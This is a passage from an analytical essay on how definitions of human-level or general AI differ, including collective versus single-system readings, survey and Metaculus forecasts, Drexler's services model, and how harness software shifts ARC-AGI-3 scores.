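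This definition is stricter than Müller and Bostrom's because it covers every occupation of the relevant kind instead of most, and compares AI with someone better than nine in ten professionals instead of a typical human. It is weaker because it leaves out mainly physical work, which includes many of the largest occupations. AI could meet it and still be unable to stock shelves, clean houses or care for people at home. Depending on how one counts, such an AI might not be able to do "most human professions", as Müller and Bostrom's definition requires.

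The 90th-percentile standard does not specify how many systems may share the work, so unless the question does, a forecaster must also choose between the collective and single-system readings here.

The median respondent gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. These dates are for the panel's agreement, which could come after AGI itself if some members were slow to accept that AI had met the standard.

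The assumption makes the dates earlier. A forecaster might give an 80 per cent chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it does arrive by then, an even chance that it comes by 2050. The overall probability of AGI by 2050 is then $0.8 \times 0.5$, or 40 per cent, so without the assumption this forecaster's date for an even chance is later than 2050. AI Impacts' dates of 2042 and 2098 do not have this condition, so they are not directly comparable with LEAP's.

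Much of the 48-year difference between LEAP's 2050 and AI Impacts' 2098 disappears if both forecasts are conditional on arrival before 2100. AI Impacts' 2023 forecast for FAOL was 10 per cent by 2037 and 50 per cent by 2116. A straight line between those points gives about 42 per cent by 2100, and half of that, 21 per cent, by about 2059. The median date is therefore around 2059 among futures in which FAOL arrives before 2100, although the unconditional date is 2116. Both questions are about every occupation, but only AI Impacts included the physical ones, and that explains at most part of the 48 years.

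A fairer comparison is the probability of each milestone by the end of the century. LEAP's median was 80 per cent for non-physical occupations, and AI Impacts' respondents in 2024 gave about 50 per cent for all occupations. Physical work may explain some of the 30-point gap, since a person who expects slow progress in robotics should give the broader milestone a lower probability. The LEAP respondents also answered more than a year later, after considerable progress in AI, and their views may differ from those of conference authors. According to Portfolio, the median LEAP expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies.

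Leaving out physical work cannot explain the difference between HLMI and FAOL in the same way, because AI Impacts' definitions of both include it. It could matter only if respondents forgot about physical tasks when they estimated a date for HLMI, and their answers about the last occupations to be automated suggest that physical work was not their main concern. A survey could test this by randomly dividing one panel into three groups and asking one about every task, one about every occupation and one about every non-physical occupation. If physical work were the cause, the dates for every task and every non-physical occupation would be close together, and the date for every occupation would be much later.

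## Definitions that let many machines count together

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey that used the word "collectively" to let several machines share the work. The survey used HLMI for "human-level machine intelligence", rather than "high-level machine intelligence", and defined it as existing when "machines are collectively able to perform almost all tasks" that are economically relevant. "Almost all" means more than 90 per cent, and machines must do the tasks better than "the median human paid to do that task in 2019".

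### What the 2019 wording settles

One of Müller and Bostrom's respondents had asked whether a system programmed for a single profession would qualify. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, such a system would count towards the total along with every other machine, so their respondents were estimating when machines would collectively meet the definition. Respondents also no longer had to decide whether "most" meant 51 or 80 per cent.

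Comparing machines with people paid to do the task avoids most of the problems with "typical human". A surgical robot has to outperform the median surgeon, and the general public's skills don't matter. The comparison is with surgeons working in 2019, so later improvements in surgeons' tools presumably don't raise the standard. The standard is still high, because equalling the median surgeon isn't enough.

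A note told respondents that the tasks were all those in O\*NET, the US database of occupations. Physical work therefore counts, since O\*NET covers cleaners and roofers as well as accountants. Using O\*NET also keeps the list from changing as occupations come and go.

As in the 2016 survey, respondents were to ignore tasks that law or culture reserves for humans. AI Impacts justifies this kind of exception by pointing out that if a few customers insist on human waiters, machines cannot completely replace people in that job, but this makes little difference to anything else. Without the exception, such preferences could delay HLMI indefinitely under a definition that covers every task.

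Zhang and colleagues set no limit on cost, so a machine could count even if no employer could afford it. AI Impacts considers cost essential for predicting whether AI will replace people in the labour market, but not for predicting how people will react to the first human-level machine. The 2019 definition therefore suits the second question better, despite its economic vocabulary.

### How to count 90 per cent of tasks

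Zhang and colleagues do not explain how to weight the tasks. The natural interpretation is that each task counts once. If O\*NET listed 20 tasks for each occupation, the ability to do all of a mathematician's tasks would then raise the machines' score as much as the ability to do all of a care aide's. Care aides outnumber mathematicians by about 2,000 to 1, so a respondent who weighted tasks by the hours people spend on them would give the aides' work about 2,000 times as much weight.

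Like a count of occupations, the score also depends on how finely the list divides the work. If machines can do 91 of 100 tasks and the list's compilers split three of the other nine into two tasks each, the share falls to 88 per cent, which no longer counts as HLMI. Naming O\*NET as the list reduces this problem, but few respondents can have known its contents in detail.

A high percentage of tasks does not guarantee a high percentage of occupations. Let every occupation consist of $k$ tasks, and let $u$ be the share of all tasks that machines cannot do. An occupation is incomplete if machines cannot do at least one of its tasks, so at most a share $uk$ of occupations can be incomplete, and

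$$C_{title} \ge 1 - uk.$$

To guarantee that machines can do more than half of occupations completely, $u$ must be below $1/(2k)$. With 20 tasks per occupation, machines would need to do more than 97.5 per cent of all tasks. At 95 per cent, the tasks they cannot do might include one from every occupation, so they could not do any occupation completely. In that case, they would meet the 2019 definition but fail a strict reading of Müller and Bostrom's.

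Conversely, machines that could do all the work in 60 out of 100 such occupations, and none in the other 40, would cover most professions but only 60 per cent of tasks. Neither definition is therefore always stricter. A consistent forecaster could expect either milestone first, depending on whether they think automation will take over some tasks in every occupation or finish some occupations before it starts on others.

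If O\*NET does not list the work of joining tasks together, machines could also exceed 90 per cent without being able to do it. This is more likely to matter when machines are counted collectively, because separate machines have to exchange information that a single worker remembers.

### The forecasts and the change of wording

Zhang and colleagues sent survey invitations to all 2,652 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2018. They received 524 responses, but 214 respondents had skipped the forecasting questions, and the team excluded a few others whose answers were inconsistent or unreadable. Together, the remaining 289 forecasts gave a 50 per cent chance of HLMI by 2060.

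The researchers also contacted the 352 people who had answered the 2016 survey about machines that do "every task". Of the 84 who replied, they could match 49 to their earlier answers. This group received the 2016 definition again, so a change of wording could not explain any change in their forecasts.

| Respondents | Year asked | Definition | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 sample | 2016 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2058 |
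| 289 new respondents | 2019 | Over 90% of tasks, collectively | 2060 |
| 49 people asked twice | 2016 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2062 |
| The same 49 people | 2019 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2076 |

The date for the 2016 sample differs from the 2061 in the original report because Zhang and colleagues combined the answers differently. They fitted a gamma curve to each person's forecast, as the earlier team had, but then took the median of each of the curve's two parameters instead of averaging the probabilities. They preferred this method partly because extreme answers affect it less. Both methods assume that every respondent thinks HLMI will eventually arrive, which some may not have believed.

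The 14-year shift among the 49 people was not statistically significant, and neither was the difference between the 2016 sample and the new respondents. When Zhang and colleagues split the 49 by question format, they found a significant shift among those who gave probabilities for fixed years ($p = 0.03$) but not among those who gave years ($p = 0.86$). A change of opinion about AI should have appeared in both formats, so the fixed-year result is weak evidence that these researchers had become more cautious.

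These numbers give two estimates of the definition's effect, though they may not be reliable. In 2019, people who received the "collectively" wording gave a date 16 years earlier than people who received "every task". An earlier date is expected, since it should be easier for machines to do over 90 per cent of tasks at any cost than to do every task more cheaply than humans. The second estimate comes from changes over time. Forecasts moved 14 years later where the wording stayed the same and two years later where it became easier to satisfy, so the new wording could be said to have made the date 12 years earlier.

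Neither calculation isolates the effect of the wording. The 49 people had volunteered twice, and in 2016 they already gave a date four years later than the whole sample did. People with undergraduate degrees from Asia, who tend to give earlier dates, made up 14 per cent of those who replied the second time and 29 per cent of those who did not. The new respondents came from a different year's conferences. Only the 49 were asked to assume that science would continue without major disruption, which should have made their dates earlier and may have hidden part of the effect of the wording. The fixed years also differed slightly, as the longest was 50 years for the new respondents and 40 for the others.

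Sampling error is also large with 49 people, and the question's format affected the answers substantially. In a regression that controlled for respondents' backgrounds, those who gave years expected a wait about 43 per cent shorter than those who gave probabilities. (Zhang and colleagues write 57 per cent, but that is the coefficient on a logarithmic scale.) Zhang and colleagues caution that none of the regression results would remain significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

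Even a perfect comparison of the two definitions would not show what difference the word "collectively" makes, because the definitions also differ in the share of tasks, the condition on cost and the standard of performance. To measure the word's effect, a survey would have to split one sample randomly in half, ask one half the 2019 question as written, and ask the other half the same question with "machines are collectively able" changed to "one machine is able".

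Another result raises doubts about whether respondents applied the new definition task by task. Each respondent also forecast three narrower milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a best-selling novel. For 13 of the 18 milestones that appeared in both surveys, the new respondents gave an earlier date than the 2016 sample had. The forecast for a best-selling novel moved from 2059 to 2034, but the forecast for HLMI hardly changed. Zhang and colleagues also found no correlation between a person's date for HLMI and their dates for the milestones. If respondents had estimated when machines would pass 90 per cent by thinking about particular tasks, those who expected machines to do those tasks sooner should have given earlier dates for HLMI.

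### Individually or collectively

A definition can also allow both one machine and many. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) summarises an attempt to map the main disagreements about catastrophic risks from AI and how they depend on one another. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of the project's series of posts explaining its model, defines HLMI as machines that can, "either individually or collectively", perform almost all the economically relevant information-processing tasks that humans perform, or can quickly learn to perform them.

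The MTAIR project chose "high-level machine intelligence" over "human-level machine intelligence", "artificial general intelligence" and "transformative AI" because people often see those terms as "baking in assumptions" about intelligence or advanced AI that not everyone accepts. Müller and Bostrom had given a similar reason for coining the term. The definition of AGI in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Artificial intelligence*, for example, would exclude a collection of narrow systems. The project wanted to include debates about whether high-level intelligence might be distributed and "non-agentic", meaning it would not act as an agent with its own goals, and a term that ruled out collections would have decided part of that debate in advance.

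The MTAIR definition also covers a machine that could quickly teach itself a job but has not yet done so, a case that Müller and Bostrom's wording left unclear. "Quickly" is relative to humans, so the time allowed presumably depends on the job. Learning radiology in a year would be quick compared with a medical student, but taking a year to learn dishwashing would be slow.

Other parts of the definition are looser than Zhang and colleagues' version. It gives no percentage for "almost all" and does not specify how well machines must perform the tasks. It also leaves out physical work, except for the information processing it involves. If a machine could plan a roofer's job but not climb the ladder, whether it had done "almost all" of the relevant tasks would depend on how someone separated the planning from the climbing.

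### Drexler's case for services

The collective reading matters mainly if many systems together could cover most human work before anyone builds a general one. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that a growing collection of AI services could do so. A service is a type of task, such as translation or image recognition, that a system performs for a user or another system. He calls the eventual result "comprehensive AI services".

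Drexler's argument starts with how AI develops. Researchers and engineers build AI systems through a series of tasks, including designing training methods, creating benchmarks, searching for better network architectures and designing chips. If advances in AI gradually make it possible to automate all human tasks, they will make it possible to automate these too. Drexler points to 2017 work in which programs searched for better training settings, learning rules and network designs. People still had to define what the programs searched through, and he expected fundamental innovations to depend on human insight for some time.

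Automated AI development can be a set of services. If someone requested something no existing system could do, some services would interpret the request and ask for clarification, others would propose designs, and others would build, test, monitor and upgrade the new system. Each new service extends what the collection can do. Drexler summarizes the idea as "automated service development is general intelligence" in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), the slides for a workshop talk.

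No system in the collection has to be able to do everything. Drexler describes the tasks of AI research as loosely coupled, and argues that none requires universal competence. A translation system does not need to be able to develop AI, just as a human translator does not need to know how to run a medical school. Some services would specialise in combining others, so a user with a complicated request would not have to find and connect the right services.

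Drexler also separates learning from competence. A person learns a job and does it with the same brain. In AI, developers run a learning algorithm to produce a system, and the finished system need not contain the algorithm. Developers can also pool experience, so every self-driving car benefits from the millions of miles all the cars drive in a day. A perfectly general learning algorithm would still lack any particular skill until someone supplied the time, data and computing power to learn it. For these reasons, he thinks it misleading to picture advanced AI as one very capable learner that resembles a person.

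Drexler argues mainly against the idea of an "AGI agent", a single system that acts in the world and improves itself. He considers such agents harder to build than services and thinks they could add little. He allows for broad services as well as narrow ones, and even translation, his example of a bounded task, might benefit from deep knowledge of history, chemistry and engineering. One large model that answered requests about most professions could be a service in his sense and also meet the single-system reading. His argument therefore shows how HLMI might arrive without a general agent, and makes its arrival without a general system plausible, but it is not a prediction of which form the services will take.

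### Replies to Drexler

*Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), a blog post written after several discussions of the model with Drexler, describes the ideas as important but is sceptical of many of the conclusions. In *Review of Eric Drexler, Reframing Superintelligence*, Alexander (2019) accepts that task-oriented services might be easier to control than agents, but worries that malicious people could misuse them and that it would be hard to ensure the systems aimed at broadly good outcomes. Even if these safety concerns are justified, a collection of services could still do most human work.

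A more relevant reply is that a collection of skills lacks some of what makes general intelligence useful. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, from the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book about AI risk, compares two drivers. Alice has memorised particular routes, while Beth works out her routes from an understanding of the map. Alice may be faster on the roads she knows, but Beth drives better everywhere else. Beth can also use her knowledge to avoid rush-hour traffic or design the streets of another town. On this view, some kinds of learning produce "mental gears" that people can reuse in many situations, and a stock of memorised solutions cannot replace them.

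Drexler could respond that the collection doesn't need Alice to be flexible, because a development service can produce another Alice for each new town. But that service would need some of Beth's flexibility to handle requests that nobody foresaw. The general ability would then be in the systems that develop other systems, rather than in the ones that do the work. Drexler accepts this in his slide, where he calls automated service development a form of general intelligence. It is still disputed whether many specialised research services could supply this ability together, or whether it depends on knowledge that must be held in one system. The example of the drivers illustrates the second possibility but doesn't establish it.

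Specialised systems may also fail at the jobs they already do. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) describes the AI of its time as extremely good at specific tasks but brittle and in need of a great deal of data. It could fail when a situation differed slightly from what was familiar. Such differences are common in real jobs, so a service that passes a test may be unable to do the same task at work. If each service needs broad understanding to handle exceptions, the machines in the collection will be less narrow than the word "service" suggests, and high-level machine intelligence in the collective sense will arrive later than successful demonstrations imply.

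Another objection is that developers may have a strong incentive to build general agents. Someone might pay a great deal for a single agent that could be told to make money without being told how. A collection of services would help businesses produce things, but its owner would still have to decide what to do with it. Drexler expects people to want to keep such strategic decisions for themselves. If he is wrong, developers may build general agents long before the collection of services is complete, and the collective and single-system definitions would then be met closer together in time.

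### Whether a collection could learn new jobs

The main practical difference between many narrow systems and one general system is that the general system can take up new work. But people learn jobs and build machines for new jobs, so a collection that can do everything people do must include systems that can do these things too. The collection could then take up an occupation that appeared after its developers had finished building it, and the choice between the two readings would matter much less.

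This argument depends on the share of tasks that a definition covers. One of the tasks people do is becoming able to do an unfamiliar job, whether by learning it or by building a system that can do it. Under a definition that covers every task, the collection must be able to do this too. In Grace and colleagues' version, it would even have to do so better and more cheaply than human workers. A collection without this ability could still meet a definition that covers only most tasks or professions.

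The argument for "every task" has a weak point in how it describes learning. If learning to be a paralegal and learning to be a roofer are listed as separate tasks, a different machine could master each. The collection could then learn every job on the list but not one that nobody had listed. To rule this out, "every task" must include the open-ended task of learning whatever job comes next. That seems reasonable, since employers retrain people for work that did not exist when they left school. But a forecaster who thinks of tasks only as items such as folding laundry could overlook this kind of learning.

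A collection that can learn new jobs is also not yet one trained system. It might build a new narrow machine each time. To meet the single-system reading, somebody would still have to develop a system that could do most of the work alone, and human researchers may not have managed this by then. But a collection that could do every task could also do the remaining research. If that research would take people $R$ years and the machines work $s$ times as fast, the delay is

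$$T_{single} - T_{coll} \approx \frac{R}{s}.$$

Twenty years of human research would take two years at ten times the speed. The gain could be much smaller if progress depends on slow experiments. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* treats the importance of physical processes that nobody can speed up as a significant point of disagreement. Drexler's argument suggests that people might also not build the single system because nobody needs it. The two dates are therefore more likely to be close in a survey about when each kind of HLMI will be feasible than in one about when each will exist.

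The argument fails for a definition that requires only "most professions." Suppose there are 100 professions, and 60 machines can each do a different one. None of those 60 professions is AI research, and although some of the machines can learn new techniques within their own profession, none can learn another. Together, the machines satisfy Müller and Bostrom's definition on the collective reading. But if a new profession appears, none of them can do it, and the collection cannot produce a machine that can.

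The argument still fails if the share is raised to 90 per cent. O\*NET has data on 923 occupations, and at 20 tasks each the list would contain 18,460 tasks. Machines could be unable to do 1,845 of them and still exceed 90 per cent. That is enough to leave out 92 entire occupations, which could easily include all those that involve AI research. The missing tasks would probably not be random, either. When AI Impacts asked researchers which occupations would be among the last to be automated, they most often named ones in computing, mathematics and the sciences. If they are right, developing new systems could be among the last 10 per cent of tasks.

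The MTAIR project overlooks this difference in its own reasoning. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* concludes that HLMI should be able to fully automate the discovery of new technology, "since it can do all economically useful tasks", but the project's definition requires only "almost all". The definition's clause about quick learning does not solve the problem, because it gives machines another way to qualify and does not require every collection to be able to learn. The clause also refers to tasks that humans already perform, so a collection could meet it without being able to take on new ones.

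The number of machines therefore matters more for Müller and Bostrom's question than for the later one about every task. An expert who expects machines to do every task can also expect them to learn new jobs, even if they begin as separate systems. But if machines only have to do most professions, the expert must decide whether a collection of systems that cannot learn a new profession is enough.

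## Definitions that require one system

Two questions on Metaculus, a website where people forecast events, exclude collections of narrow systems. They ask when someone will first announce a "weakly general" AI system and a "general" one. Each requires "a single unified software system" that can pass four tests and is not "cobbled together as a set of sub-systems specialized to tasks like the above".

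An early version of the weaker question appears in Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, and Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the stronger one for another forecasting site. Their tests are:

| Kind of test | "Weakly general" system | "General" system |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the type used for the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try to expose the machine |
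| Knowledge and reasoning | Score 90% on Winograd questions, which ask what an ambiguous pronoun refers to | Score at least 75% in every subject of a large question set, and 90% on average |
| Mathematics or programming | Reach the 75th percentile of students on the SAT mathematics section, using images of the pages | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems with its first answer |
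| Action | Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model car from written instructions, using suitable robot hardware |

A typical college-educated person should find the weaker tests easy, but only some people need to be able to pass the stronger ones. The early version of the weaker question also allowed fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data.

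Neither question mentions professions, although the early version cites a survey that gave an even chance of HLMI by 2040. Four separate programs could pass the four tests and be useless for anything else, including jobs such as accounting and roofing. The unity clause makes the tests better evidence of wider ability, because a system that can do four such different things without a dedicated part for each can probably do others. Passing would still not prove wider ability, since developers could train one model on exactly those four tasks and it might do badly at everything else.

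### How Metaculus checks for unity

Metaculus says a unified system should be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an exam question, or to describe its progress and identify objects while playing the game or building the car. Metaculus does not intend this as an extra test of introspection. The idea seems to be that a program built only to play games could not talk about them.

A bundle could pass this check if developers connected a game-playing program to a language model that reads a log of its moves and describes them. An observer who saw only the descriptions could not tell whether the same system had played the game. A single network might also fail the check if it played well but could not put its strategy into words.

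The rules do not require anyone to examine how the system works inside. A public demonstration or a credible statement by the developers can settle either question. If people dispute whether a system meets the weaker criteria, the question's author and two AI experts of his choice vote. A similar committee can settle the stronger question. The judges could ask for technical details, but they would still have to decide whether a system counts as one system when its parts are broad and not specialised to the four tests, such as one component for all images and another for all language.

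The single-system reading of HLMI matches the clause most closely. A separate fine-tuned version of one model for each test would satisfy the common-base reading, but would hardly be "a single system applicable to many problems", the wording in both questions.

### Why the gap between the dates does not measure the clause

An October 2026 copy of Metaculus's question list gave median forecasts of 3 September 2027 for the weakly general system and 8 November 2030 for the general one. About 1,800 people had forecast the first date and 1,900 the second.

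The gap of just over three years is not the effect of requiring one system, because both questions require it. What changes between them is the tests. The stronger question adds a robot task, a harder Turing test and expert-level exams, any of which could account for the delay. To measure the effect of unity, Metaculus would have to keep the tests fixed and drop the clause:

$$\text{effect of the clause} = T^{\,weak}_{single} - T^{\,weak}_{coll}.$$

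Metaculus has forecasts of when a single system will pass the four weaker tests and when one will pass the stronger tests, but not of when separate systems could pass the four weaker tests between them. That date can't be later than the single-system date for those tests, and it could be much earlier.

The gap between the two forecasts has also narrowed. An October 2025 copy of *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) showed medians of 17 October 2027 for the weaker system and June 2033 for the stronger one, more than five and a half years apart. A year later, the median for the weaker system was only six weeks earlier, while the median for the stronger one was about two and a half years earlier. Forecasters had apparently become more optimistic about the harder tests.

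### Levels of AGI

Metaculus sets a single threshold for each question. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, proposed "Levels of AGI", which rates performance and generality separately. In the definitions quoted by Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, performance is how a system compares with humans on a given task, and generality is "the range of tasks for which an AI system reaches a target performance threshold".

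Generality therefore depends on how high the threshold is. If $q_s(t)$ is the percentile of skilled adults that system $s$ matches on task $t$, and there are $n$ tasks, its breadth at threshold $\theta$ could be written as

$$B_s(\theta) = \frac{|\{t : q_s(t) \ge \theta\}|}{n}.$$

Raising $\theta$ never increases the breadth. A system might match the median skilled adult on 80 per cent of tasks but reach the 90th percentile on only 10 per cent, so it would count as general at the lower threshold and narrow at the higher one.

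"Competent AGI" is the level closest to Müller and Bostrom's HLMI. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, it requires performance at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks. "Skilled adults" avoids the ambiguity of "typical human", but the definition measures performance by task, so a Competent AGI might be unable to do one essential task in every profession. *Defining AI Agents* explains that Morris and colleagues accept that a body would make a system more general, but do not require one.

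These levels describe "an AI system", but they don't clearly rule out a bundle of narrow systems. Morris and colleagues judge what a system can do, not how it does it. A table from their paper, reproduced on the blog Zbigatron, lists Amazon Mechanical Turk as "General Non-AI". Mechanical Turk is an online marketplace where customers pay many people to do small tasks. No worker has to be able to do every task, so the marketplace is general only as a collective. If a crowd can be general in this sense, a thousand narrow programs behind one interface presumably could be too.

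The bundle would have more trouble with the "metacognitive tasks like learning new skills" that the version of the table in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* includes among a general system's tasks. A fixed collection of narrow programs could not learn new skills, but one that built new programs might. The levels therefore more clearly exclude systems that cannot learn than systems with many parts.

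They also leave open which tasks to test. Google DeepMind returned to this problem in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, which argues that existing efforts don't cover the full range of human cognition and don't compare machines with people robustly enough.

### The abilities of one well-educated adult

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) base their definition on the human mind instead of a list of tasks. They count an AI as an AGI if it at least equals "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Their list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists derived from more than a century of cognitive test data. The list has ten broad abilities, including general knowledge, reasoning, working memory, visual processing and speed. Each is worth ten points, and an AGI would score 100.

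GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 57. GPT-5 received full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but only four out of ten for working memory. Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience. The models date from 2023 and 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about the AI of late 2026.

Hendrycks and colleagues compare a system with one person's range of abilities, excluding the combined expertise of all well-educated people, and describe their target as "human-level AI, not economy-level AI". A system that scores 100 points might therefore be like a capable graduate who has not yet trained for any profession. It could presumably learn to be a radiologist, but it might not qualify as HLMI under any reading that requires it to have such abilities already.

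Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for an AI that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, more effectively and cheaply than people. They say it could come before or after AGI. Their definition is close to AI Impacts' version of HLMI.

Adding up ten scores has a drawback, which they acknowledge. A system could score 90 with no long-term memory at all, and would then have to learn the context of its work again in every session. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) responds by treating general intelligence as adequate ability in every domain, and compares models under different ways of averaging, indexed by an exponent $p$. The usual formula for such an average of ten scores $x_i$ is

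$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} x_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}.$$

With $p = 1$ this is the ordinary average, and lower values of $p$ give more weight to weak abilities. GPT-5's ten scores average 57 per cent at $p = 1$ and about 49 per cent at $p = 0.5$. The result falls to zero as $p$ approaches zero, because GPT-5 has no points for long-term memory. A system with one missing ability can therefore appear about halfway to AGI or far from it, depending on which average is used.

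Whichever way the scores are averaged, an evaluator still has to decide what counts as one system. Ten specialised programs, each with full marks for a different ability, would score 100 if the evaluator treated them as one AI. Such a bundle would be hard to build, because many of the tests combine abilities. Understanding a film, for example, requires hearing, vision and working memory together, so the programs would have to exchange a great deal of information.

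*A Definition of AGI* also does not specify how much help the system may have. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises this type of definition for its precise comparison with a well-educated adult, but points out that it does not state whether performing well when prompted is enough. If it is, a system could score 100 and still need a person to decide what it should do next, and such decisions are a large part of many jobs.

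### Arguments for requiring one system

The main argument for requiring one system is that its ability on listed work better predicts its ability on unlisted work. Muehlhauser's Kludge AI might have a component for every job on a list and still fail at a job that isn't on it. ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI on unfamiliar puzzles, goes further in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, so existing skills alone would not qualify a system, however many it had.

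But the argument supports testing for learning more directly than it supports requiring one system. A single model that cannot learn would be no better at a new profession than a collection of narrow systems that cannot learn, unless its existing knowledge happened to apply. A single system has an advantage when knowledge from one area is useful in another. For example, a system that has learned contract law and accountancy can use both to value a company. Separate programs could do this only if someone had set them up to share knowledge.

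Whether AI is one system or many also matters for AI research, because much of the concern about advanced AI is that it could improve itself. Researchers constantly run into problems that nobody has listed. For example, a bug in the training code may explain a strange test result, and noticing this requires knowledge of both. A system that could do most professions without modification would be a more plausible researcher than a collection of programs for driving, translation and bookkeeping.

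These definitions don't make a single system either necessary or sufficient for automating AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "Recursive AI" for an AI that independently conducts the entire process of AI research and development, and they list it separately from AGI because either could come first. In Drexler's account, a collection of services would do the same research. If the concern is AI that does AI research, asking forecasters about that would be simpler than inferring it from the number of systems.

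For many economic questions, it does not matter whether capabilities belong to one general system or many narrow ones. If a translation agency replaces its translators with software, they lose their jobs whether or not the software can also drive a truck. Hendrycks and colleagues separate AGI from economic value, since a narrow technology such as the iPhone can earn billions. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* notes that a general technology must also improve over time, spread throughout the economy and lead to complementary inventions to have a wide economic effect.

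The number of systems could still affect when the economic effects arrive. Developers have little incentive to build a narrow system for the 310 farm labour contractors in the US employment survey, but a general system might do their work at almost no extra development cost. Narrow systems would probably automate the large occupations first and leave many small ones to people. This would affect a measure that counts workers less than one that counts job titles.

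### Where one system ends

All of these definitions need a boundary around the system, and products often combine a trained model with other models or software.

A router, which passes each request to one of several separately trained models, gives none of them a new skill, so a bundle of narrow models still meets only the collective reading. A useful test is to remove all the models but one. If the remaining model can still do most professions, it meets the single-system reading by itself. If developers had trained the router and its components together as one network, however, the whole network would be one product of training, with no separate models to remove. Hendrycks and colleagues evaluated GPT-5 in its "Auto" mode but did not explain whether one model or several produced the answers that earned 57 points.

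A model fine-tuned separately for each job fits the common-base reading. The case is less clear if the system adapts itself. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that long-term memory could be an added module, such as a LoRA adapter, that continually adjusts a model's weights in response to experience. An engineer who swaps adapters to switch a model from radiology to translation is using two versions of a common base. A system that updates its own adapter and can still do radiology after learning translation is more like a person who has trained for two jobs. It would meet the single-system reading once it had learned most professions.

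Tools are the hardest case because people use them too. An accountant who uses a spreadsheet is still one accountant, so a model that uses a spreadsheet seems to be one system. But if the tool is a separately trained program that reads medical scans, the radiology skill is in the tool, and the model only passes on the result. A model that depended on such tools for most professions would meet only the collective reading.

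Tools that a model writes for itself are harder to classify. ARC Prize describes a setup in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could run code while it played unfamiliar games. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find a route, another to handle combat and a third to predict patrol movements. Each program was narrow, but the skill came from Astra because it wrote them all. The setup is therefore closer to one general system than to a collection that developers assembled in advance. ARC Prize still attributes the results to the model and its tools together, partly because the people it tested had no such tools.

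| Arrangement | Reading it meets if it covers most professions |
|---|---|
| Router over separately trained narrow models | Collective |
| One base model, fine-tuned separately for each job | Common-base |
| One model that relies on specialised trained systems as tools | Collective |
| One unchanged model with general tools, or tools it writes itself | Single-system |

### The effect of surrounding software on ARC-AGI-3

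A single trained model's score can depend heavily on its harness, the software that passes information between the model and a test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games whose rules the player must discover without instructions. The score compares the number of actions a system uses with the number people need. In September 2026, ARC Prize reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another.

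The "Standard" harness gives models from every company the same simple interface and lets them save notes to carry forward. The "Provider Adapter" harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and shortens long conversations by compaction, so the model can continue from its earlier work.

The headline scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 98.6 per cent with the other harness at the maximum setting, and 17.5 and 98.0 per cent at the low setting. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 per cent in OpenAI's adapter, 34 points above its score at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

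OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness at that time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages when the history became too long. The model therefore had to work out the game again at each move. Keeping its reasoning and replacing the dropped messages with summaries raised its score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

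This extra software stored and condensed the model's earlier observations and reasoning, and contained no solutions to the games. Both of Astra's scores therefore belong to one trained system, and the single-system reading gives no reason to prefer either. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports the 99.9 per cent score. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, but believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness.

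The more relevant score depends on the purpose of the test. An employer would use the model with whatever memory its maker supplies, just as a human player remembers the previous move, so the higher score better indicates what the system could do in practice. Someone comparing models from different companies needs the common interface. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably be more cautious about the higher score, because they regard long context windows as a "capability contortion", a workaround that hides a lack of long-term memory. They expect this workaround to fail on work that requires days or weeks of accumulated context. Most professions involve such work, unlike a puzzle game.

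ARC-AGI-3 does not measure professional work, and ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is an AGI. But a similar difference on a test of occupations could determine whether one model appeared able to do most of them. A forecasting question that requires a single system should therefore specify how many models the system may contain and what memory and tools it may use.

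## Tests of current AI models on the work of many occupations

Two tests released in autumn 2025 use paid work instead of puzzles, and the same AI models score very differently on them. On GDPval, OpenAI's test of office work, graders judged GPT-5.2's results at least as good as a professional's 71 per cent of the time. GPT-5.2 completed 2.5 per cent of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

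### GDPval

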